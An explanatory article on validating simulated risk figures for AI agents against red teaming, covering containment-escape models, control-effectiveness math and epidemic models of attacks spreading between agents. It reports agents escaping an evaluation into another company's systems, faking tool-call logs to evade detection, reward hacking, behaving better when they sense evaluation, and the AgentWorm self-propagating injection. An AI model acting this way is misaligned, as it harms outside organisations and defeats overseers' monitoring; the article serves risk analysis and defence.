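# Testing simulated risk projections for AI agents against live red teaming of multi-agent systems

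## What is a simulated risk projection, and what would it mean to validate one?

A simulated risk projection is an estimate of how often a system will fail. Analysts produce it by simulating the system many times with a mathematical model and counting the runs that end in failure. Engineers have made such estimates for nuclear plants and spacecraft for decades. Researchers now make them for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, keeping memory and acting on other systems. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share resources, so that one agent's output can change what another does. A projection gives the result that follows if the model's stated assumptions hold. It becomes a forecast only when someone claims that the result will actually happen.

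Suppose a consultant tells a firm that its network of agents has a 0.3% chance per run of an external incident, meaning that the agents affect an outside organisation. That figure comes from a simulation in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), in which Ozer, Erenay and Berber modelled how an agent might break out of a test environment. They started from the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran the model 100,000 times for each of four sets of security controls. With strong controls at every layer, 301 runs (0.301%) ended in an incident.

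In each run, the computer drew at random how capable an imaginary agent was and how strong the controls around it were, calculated the probabilities of five successive events, and counted an incident if all five occurred. No language model was involved. The 0.301% is therefore an average over imagined deployments of a single generic agent, and it doesn't describe the firm's own deployment, which is a network of agents. The 95% interval that Ozer and colleagues report, 0.267% to 0.335%, is easy to misread because it reflects only the randomness of the draws. Ten million runs would make it ten times narrower without adding any information about agents. Ozer and colleagues say that they chose every parameter by judgment, that the absolute percentages apply only within the model, and that the model can't give the probability of compromise for a particular deployment, so the consultant went beyond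 their claims by presenting the projection as a forecast.

If the consultant offered 0.301% as a forecast for every run, and the runs were independent, the firm should expect about one incident in 332 runs. With 1,000 runs a month, it would have a 95% chance of at least one incident in any given month.

### Red teaming and attack success rates

Another way to learn how a system fails is to attack it, which is called red teaming. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency began using it in the 1980s to test the security of classified systems. In AI, red teaming means structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. Majumdar and colleagues argue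 that most of it tests individual models and overlooks what happens when models, users and their surroundings interact.

The complaint is stronger when there are many agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe alone may be unsafe together, because their interactions produce emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole system that tests of each agent alone do not show. To look for it, testers need live red teaming, an authorised attack on a running system of real agents with real tools, memory and message channels.

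Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach a predefined goal. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the experiments of *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025), an attacking model wrote difficult scenarios for agents drawn from a society of one hundred, and other models judged the agents' behaviour. In one series, with agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judges found unsafe behaviour in 5.8% of the agents' appearances but in 13% of the scenarios, because one unsafe agent was enough for a scenario to count as a successful attack. The choice of attacking model made a larger difference. With the same attack strategy, agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved unsafely in 66.6% of appearances when one model wrote the scenarios and in 17.2% when another did. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires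 valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons between rates that do not measure the same thing.

An attack success rate also differs from the consultant's 0.3%. It is the chance of failure once a certain kind of attack is under way, while the chance of failure per run depends on how often such attacks arrive as well. If 13% of attacks succeed, then 0.26% of runs fail when one run in fifty is attacked, and 2.6% fail when one in five is. So even a perfectly measured success rate would not be enough to answer the firm's question.

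### What the firm wants the simulation for

A firm may use a simulation to choose between designs, to find out which inputs matter, or to learn how often incidents will happen, and these uses need quite different evidence. *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) says that modellers must establish validity separately for each question they use a model to answer.

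Choosing between designs requires the least accuracy from a projection. A model that overstates every rate tenfold can still rank the designs correctly. In the containment model, incidents occurred in 2.498% of runs with weak controls, 1.868% with strong network isolation alone, 1.093% with strong monitoring alone, and 0.301% with layered controls. To test whether this ranking depended on their chosen coefficients, Ozer and colleagues repeated the comparison 300 times, shifting every coefficient at random by up to 25%. Layered controls ranked best and weak controls worst every time.

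This is weaker evidence than it looks. In their equations a stronger control always lowers risk, and a shift of 25% cannot turn a helpful control into a harmful one. The layered design has the strongest setting for every control, and no other design is weaker than the weak one on any control, so apart from random noise these two had to rank first and last. The equations don't determine whether monitoring alone beats isolation alone, and the published robustness check gives no count for that pair. Running the same attacks on a real system, with a control switched on and then off, would give better evidence for a ranking. Such a test could produce a different order, for instance if one misconfiguration weakened isolation, credentials and monitoring together. Ozer and colleagues concede that a real deployment might show more of this common-cause failure than their model allows for.

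Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most by dividing the variation in a model's output among them. Under weak controls, incidents correlated most with the agent's capability (0.088), followed by weak monitoring (0.034), and least with weak authorization (0.005). The proposal to use this ranking to decide what to measure next seems sensible. But an input can rank high only if the modeller lets it vary, so using the ranking requires evidence that the assumed ranges resemble the real ones. The ranking also can't include inputs that the modeller left out. Here, those include the number of agents and the traffic between them, although about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in the incident that prompted the study.

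Validating an absolute frequency requires much more. The parameters have to fit this deployment, the structure of the model has to be right, and somebody has to have counted real incidents. Ozer and colleagues write that no real-world frequency exists for this kind of event. They instead offer a plausibility check against an earlier experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which language models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.137%. The weak-controls figure is about 18 times higher. Ozer and colleagues claim only that the modelled range is not obviously incompatible with that rate, and they acknowledge that the settings differ. But even if the two rates had agreed, reward tampering in a purpose-built experiment would be weak evidence for how often agents intrude into another company's systems.

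Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which is larger when there is less reason to trust the simulation. A factor of ten would turn 0.3% into 3%. This is prudent, but nobody can know that ten is the right factor without data from deployment, and the lack of that data was the original problem.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Much of the confusion about such figures comes from the word "validate", which has a narrower meaning in engineering than in ordinary speech.

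Verification asks whether the computer program correctly carries out the model that its designers wrote down. *Example: an analyst works out the incident probability for one set of inputs by hand and checks that the program returns the same number.*

Calibration means setting a model's parameters from data. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines it as adjusting parameters to improve agreement with a "referent", the agency's word for whatever data or knowledge one compares a model with. *Example: agents escape in 30 of 200 trials in a closed test range, and the analyst sets the escape probability to 15%.*

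Validation means comparing the model's output with observations that nobody used to build or calibrate it. *Example: the analyst writes down how many incidents the model implies for the next 1,000 trials, and then a team runs the trials and counts.*

A calibrated model will usually agree with the data used to set its parameters, so that agreement is weak evidence that the model is valid. Calibration also cannot remove structural error, which occurs when the model omits or misdescribes a mechanism and remains even if every parameter is right.

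Research papers do not always use "validation" in this sense. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) sets out to validate four phenomena by Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random draws) and calls this aim empirical falsification. It also states that all its parameters are illustrative. In its model, for example, an agent attempts a catastrophic action with probability 0.005 in normal conditions and 0.10 under a trigger. Such a simulation can usefully show whether a phenomenon follows from the assumptions. But no fact about any real agent could have changed the result, so it is not validation in the sense the firm needs.

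Sargent adds that modellers should fix the accuracy they require before they build the model, or very early on. The accuracy the firm needs depends on the decision it is making. If it would deploy its agents at any risk below 1%, the true rate could be three times the projected 0.3% without changing the decision, so a test only needs to detect errors larger than that. He also points out that success under many sets of conditions does not guarantee that a model is valid everywhere in its intended domain, while one clear failure makes it invalid. The factor he ranks highest is whether anyone can observe the system and collect data on it. Agents are also harder to validate because they keep changing. Reid and colleagues note that a new tool or a reworded prompt in effect produces a different agent, so a validated figure may no longer hold after the next update.

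### From equations to production

How much a comparison proves depends on where the observations come from. NASA grades validation evidence from 0 to 4. Level 0 means insufficient evidence, and level 1 means that the concept behind the model is sound. For level 2, the results must agree with measurements from a similar system; for level 3, with the real system in a representative environment; and for level 4, with the real system in its actual operating environment, across its full range of operation. The 0.3% projection could reach level 1 at most. Higher levels require tests that are progressively closer to the firm's own system and operating conditions, and each step towards realism involves a trade-off.

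The simulations furthest from reality consist only of equations. They take little compute, so Ozer and colleagues could run their robustness check on 12 million simulated runs. Static estimates, whose parameters do not change as agents interact, fit most naturally here. A static estimate can include plenty of randomness, but if it gives an agent a 5% chance of passing on a harmful instruction, that chance is the same at the hundredth message as at the first, whatever the other agents have written in between. Real agents keep a history of their interactions, and Reid and colleagues observe that they may behave quite differently after several rounds.

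The next step puts actual language models into a simulated world. Reid and colleagues call this "simulation", but it differs from a parameterised simulation such as the containment model, which has only chosen numbers and no working agents. Here the agents converse and accumulate memory, and experimenters can still vary one thing at a time. They pay for model calls and for judges, which may themselves be language models and make mistakes. The world is also still simplified. In *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations*, a supervising model decided which agent acted next and ended any scenario after ten interactions, so behaviour that takes longer to develop could not appear. Adding detail helps only up to a point, because a more complex world is harder to calibrate to any particular deployment.

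In a sandbox, real agents use real tools on real files and credentials, inside an environment that the testers have sealed off. Their mistakes have technical effects that nobody scripted. It is hard to build a faithful copy of the firm's systems and keep it sealed, and the seal can fail. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 22 incidents. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and only one in deployment. The other three began in training or evaluation environments and spilled over into public services. The incidents show that a test can harm people, but the counts do not show that testing is more dangerous than use, because they partly reflect where developers look and what they publish.

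Unlike a copy, a live internal platform includes the memory that agents have built up over months, the staff who instruct them, and other teams' agents, which the testers did not configure. An attack on it touches working data, so the red team needs permission, limits and a way to stop. Close supervision can distort the result. Reid and colleagues caution that a pilot with more human oversight than the eventual deployment may hide coordination failures that appear once that oversight is reduced.

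Production adds outsiders, including attackers who choose their own methods and timing, and consequences that nobody can undo by resetting a machine. It is the only place to observe the frequency that the consultant claimed to know. But the firm cannot freely stage attacks on customers and strangers, and natural incidents accumulate slowly. At 50 runs a month and a true rate of 0.3%, the first incident would take more than six months to occur on average, and one incident would still be too little data to estimate the rate well.

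## How does a simulation turn assumptions into a risk figure?

The model behind the 0.3% projection, by Ozer and colleagues, splits an external incident into five events, all of which have to happen. The agent first takes a prohibited shortcut to a better score (reward hacking). It then reaches a network path outside its test environment, obtains credentials or other authority to act there, and keeps that access long enough to use it. Finally, monitoring and authorization checks fail to stop it before the effects reach another organisation. The approach comes from event trees, which break a rare accident into a sequence of more common failures. Multiplying the probabilities of the events, each given that the earlier ones have happened, gives the probability of the incident.

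### Seven inputs and five equations

Each run starts with seven numbers between 0 and 1. Three describe the agent and its task, namely capability, reward pressure and task difficulty. The other four are the strengths of network isolation, credential control, monitoring and authorization. The program draws each number from a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, set where the values cluster. The mean is a/(a + b).

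Capability follows Beta(5, 3), with a mean of 0.625, and reward pressure and difficulty each follow Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.571. These means are above 0.5 because the case concerns capable agents on difficult tasks. A weak control follows Beta(2, 5), with a mean strength of 0.286. A strong control follows Beta(7, 2) when it is the only strong one and Beta(8, 2) in the layered configuration, so the layered design has more strong controls and each is slightly stronger on average.

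For each stage, the program adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds, x, and converts x to a probability with the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^−x), so log-odds of 0 give 50%. The inputs for controls are their weaknesses, and a control's weakness is 1 minus its strength. The equations below come from the appendix by Ozer and colleagues. The probabilities are hand calculations with every input at its mean.

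| Stage | Log-odds | Weak controls | Layered controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −3.0 + 1.7 × capability + 1.3 × reward pressure + 1.1 × task difficulty | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Containment escape | −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Usable access | −2.5 + 1.7 × capability + 1.8 × credential weakness | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Persistence | −2.4 + 1.4 × capability + 1.1 × monitoring weakness | 0.32 | 0.21 |
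| Detection failure | −1.4 + 2.3 × monitoring weakness + 1.2 × authorization weakness | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| All five | Product of the five probabilities | 2.1% | 0.23% |

For containment escape under weak controls, for instance, the log-odds are −2.2 + 2.1 × 0.625 + 1.4 × 0.714 = 0.11, which gives a probability of 0.53. In a real run, the program draws new inputs and decides the outcome of each stage at random, weighted by the calculated probability.

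### Why the average case gives the wrong average

The average case under weak controls gives 2.1%, but the simulation gives 2.498%. The gap is far too large to be simulation noise, and nearly all of it comes from capability.

Capability has a standard deviation of 0.16. If the agent is one standard deviation more capable than average and nothing else changes, the product rises from 2.1% to 3.9%. If it is one standard deviation less capable, the product falls to 1.1%. The rise is bigger than the fall, so the mean of these two cases, 2.5%, is above the original 2.1%. Varying the other six inputs as well makes little further difference.

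The asymmetry arises because capability appears in four of the five equations, so a capable agent has better odds at four stages at once. If the program drew a separate capability for each stage, a high draw at one stage would often be combined with a low draw at another, and the projection would be only about 2.2%. Nuclear risk analysts use the term "state-of-knowledge correlation" for a related problem, in which several inputs depend on the same uncertain value. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) has an appendix on it (a PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment). When the same trait helps an attack at several stages, an analyst who multiplies average stage probabilities will usually get too low a figure.

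### Where the ranking of controls comes from

Strong network isolation alone leaves 74.8% of the weak-controls risk, strong monitoring alone leaves 43.8%, and layered controls leave 12.0%. This order follows from the equations. Isolation appears in one equation, with a weight of 1.4. Monitoring appears in two, with weights of 1.1 and 2.3, so strengthening it lowers two of the five factors. Layered controls reduce risk the most because moderate reductions in the factors multiply. The largest single drop, in detection failure, is only a little more than half, but the product of the five factors falls about ninefold.

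Reward hacking stays at 0.36 in every configuration because none of the four controls enters its equation. Ozer and colleagues name evaluator separation and objective design as the main controls at this stage, and recommend keeping the visible score separate from a hidden check. This may be good advice, but the simulation provides no evidence for it because none of the variables represents these measures.

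The sensitivity ranking also follows from the weights. Ozer and colleagues ranked capability and monitoring weakness highest and authorization weakness lowest, with credential weakness (0.0216), reward pressure (0.0213), task difficulty (0.0165) and isolation weakness (0.0130) in between. All the correlations are small because incidents are rare and the coin tosses add a lot of chance. Multiplying each input's spread by its effect on the average case gives the same order without running the simulation.

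With 100,000 runs, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.003. The correlations for credential weakness and reward pressure differ by only 0.0003, so their order is due to chance. The study's abstract also lists authorization among the most influential inputs, although it ranked last of the seven, so the abstract would mislead a firm that used it to decide what to measure next.

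### Simulation noise and model error

The 95% interval around the weak-controls figure, 2.401% to 2.595%, comes from the standard formula for a proportion, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of runs with an incident and n is the number of runs. Because the formula uses only p and n, the interval would be just as narrow if every equation in the simulation were wrong.

Noise does matter when an analyst divides the runs into small groups. Ozer and colleagues tabulate the incident rate by capability and monitoring weakness and call the result a robustness check. The rate is 0.00% in the cell with the most capable agents and the strongest monitoring, but 3.39% in the adjacent cell with slightly less capable agents. The equations imply a rate of roughly 2% for the first cell. If the cells divide each scale into equal fifths, as they appear to, only about 24 of the 100,000 runs fall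 in that cell, so a count of zero is unremarkable. The 0.00% rate is not good evidence that strong monitoring makes the most capable agents safe.

Errors in the chosen coefficients are a much bigger concern. Ozer and colleagues ran 300 draws that shifted every coefficient by up to 25%. Layered controls reduced risk by 73.9% to 98.3% relative to weak controls, with a median of 87.3%. In the middle 90% of draws, the reduction was between 81.0% and 93.0%.

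The risk that remains ranges from 1.7% to 26.1% of the weak-controls figure, a fifteenfold spread, so the result looks less stable than it sounds. Some of the spread is noise, since each draw used only 10,000 runs per configuration and layered controls typically produce about 30 incidents in that many. The published results of the test also cover only relative reductions and rankings, and the absolute rates vary much more. In the average case under weak controls, making all five constant terms 25% smaller in size raises the product from 2.1% to 8.4%, and making them 25% larger lowers it to 0.37%. These are extreme cases, because independent random factors would rarely push all five terms the same way, but they are within the range the test allowed. They differ by a factor of 23, while the ends of the published confidence interval differ by 8%.

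A perturbation test of this kind can't reveal a missing mechanism. The equation for detection failure has no term for capability, so capability's coefficient is effectively zero, and scaling it by 125% leaves it at zero. In all 300 draws, a more capable agent was no better at evading detection than a less capable one under the same monitoring and authorization. There is some reason to doubt this. Ozer and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, which found that agents trying to conceal their actions succeeded in faking their own tool-call records in about 7% of attempts. If capability entered the detection equation with the weight of 1.7 that it has for reward hacking, and nothing else changed, the average-case risk under layered controls would rise from 0.23% to 0.41%. Under weak controls, where detection already fails most of the time, it would rise from 2.1% to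 2.6%. The ranking would stay the same, but a firm with layered controls that asked about its absolute risk would have received a figure little more than half as large as it should be.

Drouin and colleagues separate the randomness of events from three kinds of uncertainty about the analysis: parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. The 25% test explores parameter uncertainty. Doubt about whether capability belongs in the detection equation is model uncertainty, and the absence of other agents from the model creates completeness uncertainty.

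Ozer and colleagues recommend using the model only to compare architectures and decide what to measure. They caution that correlations in the model do not prove that the same factors are causally important in real systems.

### Control effectiveness as a race against time

In the containment model, someone chooses a weight to represent a control's effect. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, instead try to derive the effect from how quickly damage and response unfold. They begin with a failure path. In one for a warehouse robot, a corrupted sensor reading corrupts the data, the computation runs late, the robot misses its stopping deadline, and it moves unsafely.

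Karim and colleagues then describe the path with a continuous-time Markov chain, a model in which a system jumps between states at fixed average rates and the next jump depends only on the present state. The system may be safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or catastrophic. The catastrophic state is absorbing, which means the system can't leave it. They calculate the probability of reaching that state before a deadline, once without the controls and once with them. Control effectiveness, K, is the first probability divided by the second.

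In a toy example, a compromised system reaches catastrophe at an average rate of once an hour, and a control contains the compromise at the same rate. With a one-hour deadline, the chance of catastrophe is 63% without the control and 43% with it, so K is about 1.5. With a six-minute deadline, the chances are 9.5% and 9.1%, and K is 1.05. With no deadline, they are 100% and 50%, and K is 2. K changes with the deadline even though the control is the same, so a reported K means little unless the deadline is also given.

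Both published cases use a deadline of 0.75 seconds. This suits the first case, a robot that has to stop before it hits something. The second is a bank's agent that processes loan documents, where people might take hours to notice a problem. Karim and colleagues describe the short window there as an operational slice, not the whole period of oversight. K is 1.527 for the robot and 1.339 for the bank agent. *Belief at Risk (2026)* uses a more familiar measure, the share of incidents that a control removes. If human approval cut unauthorized actions from 100 a year to 20, its effectiveness would be 0.8, which corresponds to a K of 5. By this measure, the robot's controls remove about 35% of catastrophes and the bank agent's about 25%.

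K then enters a formula for residual risk:

risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / K

Amplification represents how a failure's impact spreads across the system. Karim and colleagues also add a penalty for time the system spends in an unobservable degraded state, but over 0.75 seconds this penalty is negligible. The resulting scores are 2,563,283 for the robot and 966,412 for the bank agent. They have no unit, and Karim and colleagues say they should be used only for comparison.

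Even the comparison between the two systems rests mostly on judgment. The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank agent's, and severity multiplied by amplification alone gives a ratio of 2.64 (1.8 million × 1.65 for the robot, 0.9 million × 1.25 for the bank agent). The systems also differ in K and in the remaining factors, but these differences almost exactly offset each other. So the Markov chain, the most careful part of the construction, contributes almost nothing to the result that the robot is riskier than the bank agent. It is more useful for comparing two sets of controls on the same path, where the assigned severity cancels out.

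The paper also contains a theorem that every valid failure path yields a well-defined risk value. This guarantees that the formula returns a number, but not that the number is accurate. Karim and colleagues say they demonstrate an instance of the method and do not offer a universally calibrated estimator. The theorem covers only single paths, and they leave multi-agent settings, where controls overlap, to future work.

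### A formula borrowed from banking

Banks estimate expected credit loss by multiplying the probability that a borrower defaults, the share of the money lost after a default, and the amount at stake. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) builds the agent version from three similar factors: the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and the blast radius, or how much the agent can reach.

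The probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the hazard at each step and T is the number of steps. With a hazard of 0.4%, the probability is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps raises the probability more than proportionally, but their formula always gives less than double. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody can undo. That share depends on recoverability, which is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected.

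Their simulation covers 500,000 customer sessions of 12 steps each. An adversary triggers 3% of them. In a triggered session, the per-step hazard of financial harm rises from 0.4% to 18%, recoverability falls from 0.85 to 0.25, and the blast radius grows by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the factors' average values gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulation gives $1,775 because the factors worsen together. Capability has the same effect in the containment model, where it raises the figure by about a sixth. The effect is stronger here, doubling the figure, because an attack sharply worsens every factor at once.

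Nagaraj and Lee prove that once the risk of irreversible harm, such as a payment that nobody can recall, passes a certain level, no amount of human review or reversibility is enough, and the firm has to make the action impossible. The proof assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action, which is a large part of what it sets out to show, and they acknowledge that the result weakens if review can stop some of these actions. By their figures, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is at least $147,979 with no preventive control, against a chosen limit of $2,500. Review would have to stop more than 98% of the catastrophic actions to bring the loss under that limit. So within the model, the conclusion holds even if review stops most of these actions, but it depends on the chosen size and frequency of the losses.

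The model applies the same method to a whole fleet. With 256 independent agents, the buffer needed against recoverable losses is $153 per agent. If they all share one foundation model, it rises to $782 per agent because their failures tend to coincide. This fivefold difference depends on a correlation of 0.55, which Nagaraj and Lee also chose for illustration.

### Which inputs has anyone measured?

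In all three constructions, the values behind the published figures were chosen by judgment. Karim and colleagues write that their transition rates "encode empirical propagation, detection, and recovery hazards", but they say the published runs used default values. They hope future work will "replace expert-assigned values with measured priors". Nagaraj and Lee designed their model to take hazard, recoverability and blast radius from evaluations and red teaming, but their published runs use illustrative values.

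| Model | Measured inputs | Judged inputs | Possible sources of measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | None | Distributions of capability, reward pressure, difficulty and four control strengths; sixteen coefficients | Cyber-range experiments on single stages; anonymised incident data |
| Karim and colleagues | None shown | Transition rates, frequency, reachability, exploitability, severity, amplification | Timed records of compromise, detection and recovery in operation |
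| Nagaraj and Lee | None | Hazard, recoverability, blast radius, trigger rate, correlation, size of losses | Evaluations and red teaming for hazard and recoverability; permission settings for blast radius |

A firm can read an agent's permissions and the number of steps between human checks from its own configuration. It can't look up the capability score of 0.625 in the containment model or an isolation strength of 0.8, because no test defines what those values mean. The stage probabilities that the equations produce are easier to measure, since a team can count how often agents escape from a test range. Splitting an incident into stages helps because successes at each stage are more common than full incidents. In the average case under layered controls, 1,000 trials of the full sequence would produce about two incidents, while 200 trials of each stage would produce at least 40 successes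 at every stage. Each stage's trials would have to start in the conditions that the previous stage leaves, or multiplying the measured probabilities would not give the probability of a full incident.

Measured hazards may be too low. Nagaraj and Lee warn that an agent that can detect an evaluation may behave better during it than in deployment. If testers measured a hazard of 0.1% per step and the true value in deployment were 0.4%, the formula would give a 1.2% chance of a harmful action in a 12-step session instead of 4.7%. Running more simulations would not expose the error.

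## How is the spread of an attack between agents projected, and what has been measured?

The containment model follows one agent at a time. Nagaraj and Lee's fleet has 256 agents, but they fail together only because of an assumed correlation. Agents do not pass attacks to one another in either model. To model this spread, researchers borrow from epidemiology, especially the reproduction number, R. For agents, R is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises.

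The analogy goes back at least to 2024. As Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) recount in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, *Agent Smith* showed that an adversarial image in one simulated agent's memory could spread to others through paired conversations, and *Prompt Infection* showed the same for text that copied itself from agent to agent. Later work tries to project how far and how fast such attacks would spread.

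### The susceptible-infected-susceptible model

The simplest suitable model divides agents into infected ones, which can pass the attack on, and susceptible ones, which can catch it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents are infected and that each contacts five others per cycle. On average, 4.5 of those five are susceptible. If 40% of contacts with susceptible agents transmit the attack, each infected agent causes 1.8 new infections, for a total of 180. Operators clean up 5% of the original 100 infected agents during the same cycle, so the next cycle starts with 100 + 180 - 5 = 275 infected agents.

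In general, let c be the contacts per cycle, p the chance of transmission, g the chance of clean-up per cycle, and i the infected share. Each infected agent then causes cp(1 − i) new infections per cycle. While i is near zero this is almost cp, so an outbreak grows if cp is greater than g. As clean agents run out, growth slows, and it stops when new infections only replace the ones that operators remove. Setting cp(1 − i) equal to g gives the long-run infected share:

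i = 1 − g/(cp)

An infection lasts 1/g cycles on average, so R over its whole lifetime is cp/g, and the attack grows when R is above 1. The model assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts, that every contact is equally risky, and that an agent is as vulnerable after clean-up as it was before.

### The AgentWorm projection

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also known as ClawWorm, applied this model to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents with more than 40,000 active instances. The attack gets an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its own configuration file, carry them out at the next restart, and pass them on to agents it meets later. A trial counted as a success only if all three steps occurred. Across 2,250 trials, the success rate ranged from 0.40 for agents running on Kimi-K2.5 to 0.84 for those on Minimax-M2.5.

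To project an outbreak, Zhang and colleagues multiplied these rates by an assumed five contacts per cycle, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle. They call this figure R0, but it covers only one cycle, not the lifetime of an infection. With their assumed clean-up rate of 5% per cycle, the lifetime figure is 21 to 32 by their equations.

They project that even a population running on Kimi-K2.5 would settle at about 95% infected. The formula above gives 1 − 0.05/2.0, or 97.5%. The formula is the same in both cases, but they first convert the per-cycle figures to continuous rates:

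I* = N(1 − γc/βc), with βc = ln(1 + c × success rate) and γc = −ln(1 − g)

Here N is the number of agents. With 2.0 new infections per infected agent, the number of infected agents triples in the first cycle, which is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10. The clean-up rate becomes 0.051, and 1 − 0.051/1.10 is 95.3%. The conversion to continuous rates keeps the model from adding more infections than there are agents left to infect. Without it, with half of all agents infected and a success rate of 0.84, the model would add new infections equal to 105% of the population in one cycle, although only 50% is left to infect.

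The choice of formula hardly matters at 5% clean-up but matters a great deal at 50%, which Zhang and colleagues also tried. The table compares the two formulas with a direct count, which gives the chance that at least one of a clean agent's five contacts infects it. All figures use the success rate of 0.40.

| Method | Infected share, 5% clean-up | Infected share, 50% clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with unconverted rates | 97.5% | 75% |
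| AgentWorm's converted rates | 95.3% | 37% |
| Direct count, clean-up misses agents infected in the same cycle | 94.8% | 60% |
| Direct count, clean-up also reaches them | 94.5% | 34% |

Under heavy clean-up, the long-run share of infected agents depends mostly on whether clean-up reaches infections from the same cycle, which no experiment has tested. This timing can also determine whether there is an outbreak at all. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack dies out if agents have one contact per cycle and operators clean up half the infections. With the average success rate of 0.63, one infected agent becomes 1.63 × 0.5 = 0.8 agents after a cycle if clean-up reaches the new infections. If it doesn't, one becomes 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13, and the attack spreads.

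The projected speed is also uncertain. For Minimax-M2.5, the paper gives the time to near-total saturation as about five cycles in one place and seven to eight in another. The second figure fits the equations better, because an outbreak that starts with one agent and multiplies by at most 5.2 per cycle can't reach even 4,000 of the 40,000 agents in five cycles. Nobody has said how long a cycle lasts, so neither figure can be converted to hours or weeks.

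### What the AgentWorm experiments measured

The success rates come from real language models running on unmodified OpenClaw software, with 450 trials per model. The number of contacts and the clean-up rate are assumptions. The study did not measure R, the number of agents that one infected agent goes on to infect.

Projecting the spread requires the rate at which agents pass the attack on, which can be higher than the success rate. A trial counted as a failure if the agent refused to carry out the attacker's command, but such an agent could still pass the attack on. With Kimi-K2.5, the full attack succeeded in 40% of trials while the agent spread it in 55%, which would raise the projection from 2.0 new infections per cycle to 2.75. When Zhang and colleagues restricted which commands agents could run, the success rate fell to zero, yet agents still passed the attack on in 70% of trials. A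 firm that put the success rate into the model would project no spread, whereas the 70% figure implies 3.5 new infections per cycle.

In each contact, the infected agent could make up to three attempts on its target, each a conversation of up to eight turns. Five contacts per cycle therefore means five targets, with up to three conversations each. For Kimi-K2.5, the success rate was 0.22 on the first attempt and 0.40 after all three.

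The repeated attempts also test the assumption that every contact is equally risky. With GLM-5, the first attempt succeeded 48% of the time. If later attempts had the same independent chance, 86% of trials would have succeeded by the third attempt, but only 56% did. Part of the reason is probably that some versions of the attack nearly always worked on this model and others seldom did. In the epidemic model, an agent that resists one contact may well give in at the next. If an agent instead consistently resisted a certain attack, it would stay uninfected, and the outbreak would level off sooner than the model projects.

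Zhang and colleagues tested longer transmission with 90 relay chains, in which each newly infected agent tried to infect the next, for up to five hops. The average chain length was 4.8 when the attack travelled as an add-on package, 4.1 when it travelled as a link to a web page, and 3.0 when agents had to reproduce the text themselves. The chance of a successful hop, given that the previous one had succeeded, was 0.96, 0.86 and 0.74 respectively. When agents reproduced the text, the wording grew vaguer and less commanding at each hop. These results measure actual onward transmission, but each agent in a relay has only one target, so they can't show how an outbreak branches.

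Ideas can also change as they spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed self-spreading beliefs along chains of up to ten hops, wiping the agents' conversation history between sessions. They estimate that spread becomes exponential when an agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection at each meeting. In some chains, the transmission rate stayed just as high while the original belief faded. For example, a message about the rights of AI systems turned into a general appeal to treat other minds as real. A constant transmission rate may therefore describe the spread accurately but overstate the harm, because the message that reaches the tenth agent can differ from the one the attacker sent.

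The assumption that agents never learn is doubtful too, since an operator who cleans up an infection can also add a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions gave near-total immunity to the beliefs they studied. Warnings were less effective against AgentWorm, and the most specific one cut the success rate from 0.65 to 0.37. At five contacts per cycle, that still leaves 1.85 new infections. Running the agents' tools in a sealed container stopped the attack completely, because changes to the configuration file no longer survived a restart. Zhang and colleagues examined the public settings of 14 active deployments, and none had the container switched on.

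They expect the attack to spread more slowly in practice than in their tests, because other traffic would dilute it, people might notice it, and some operators would have stricter settings.

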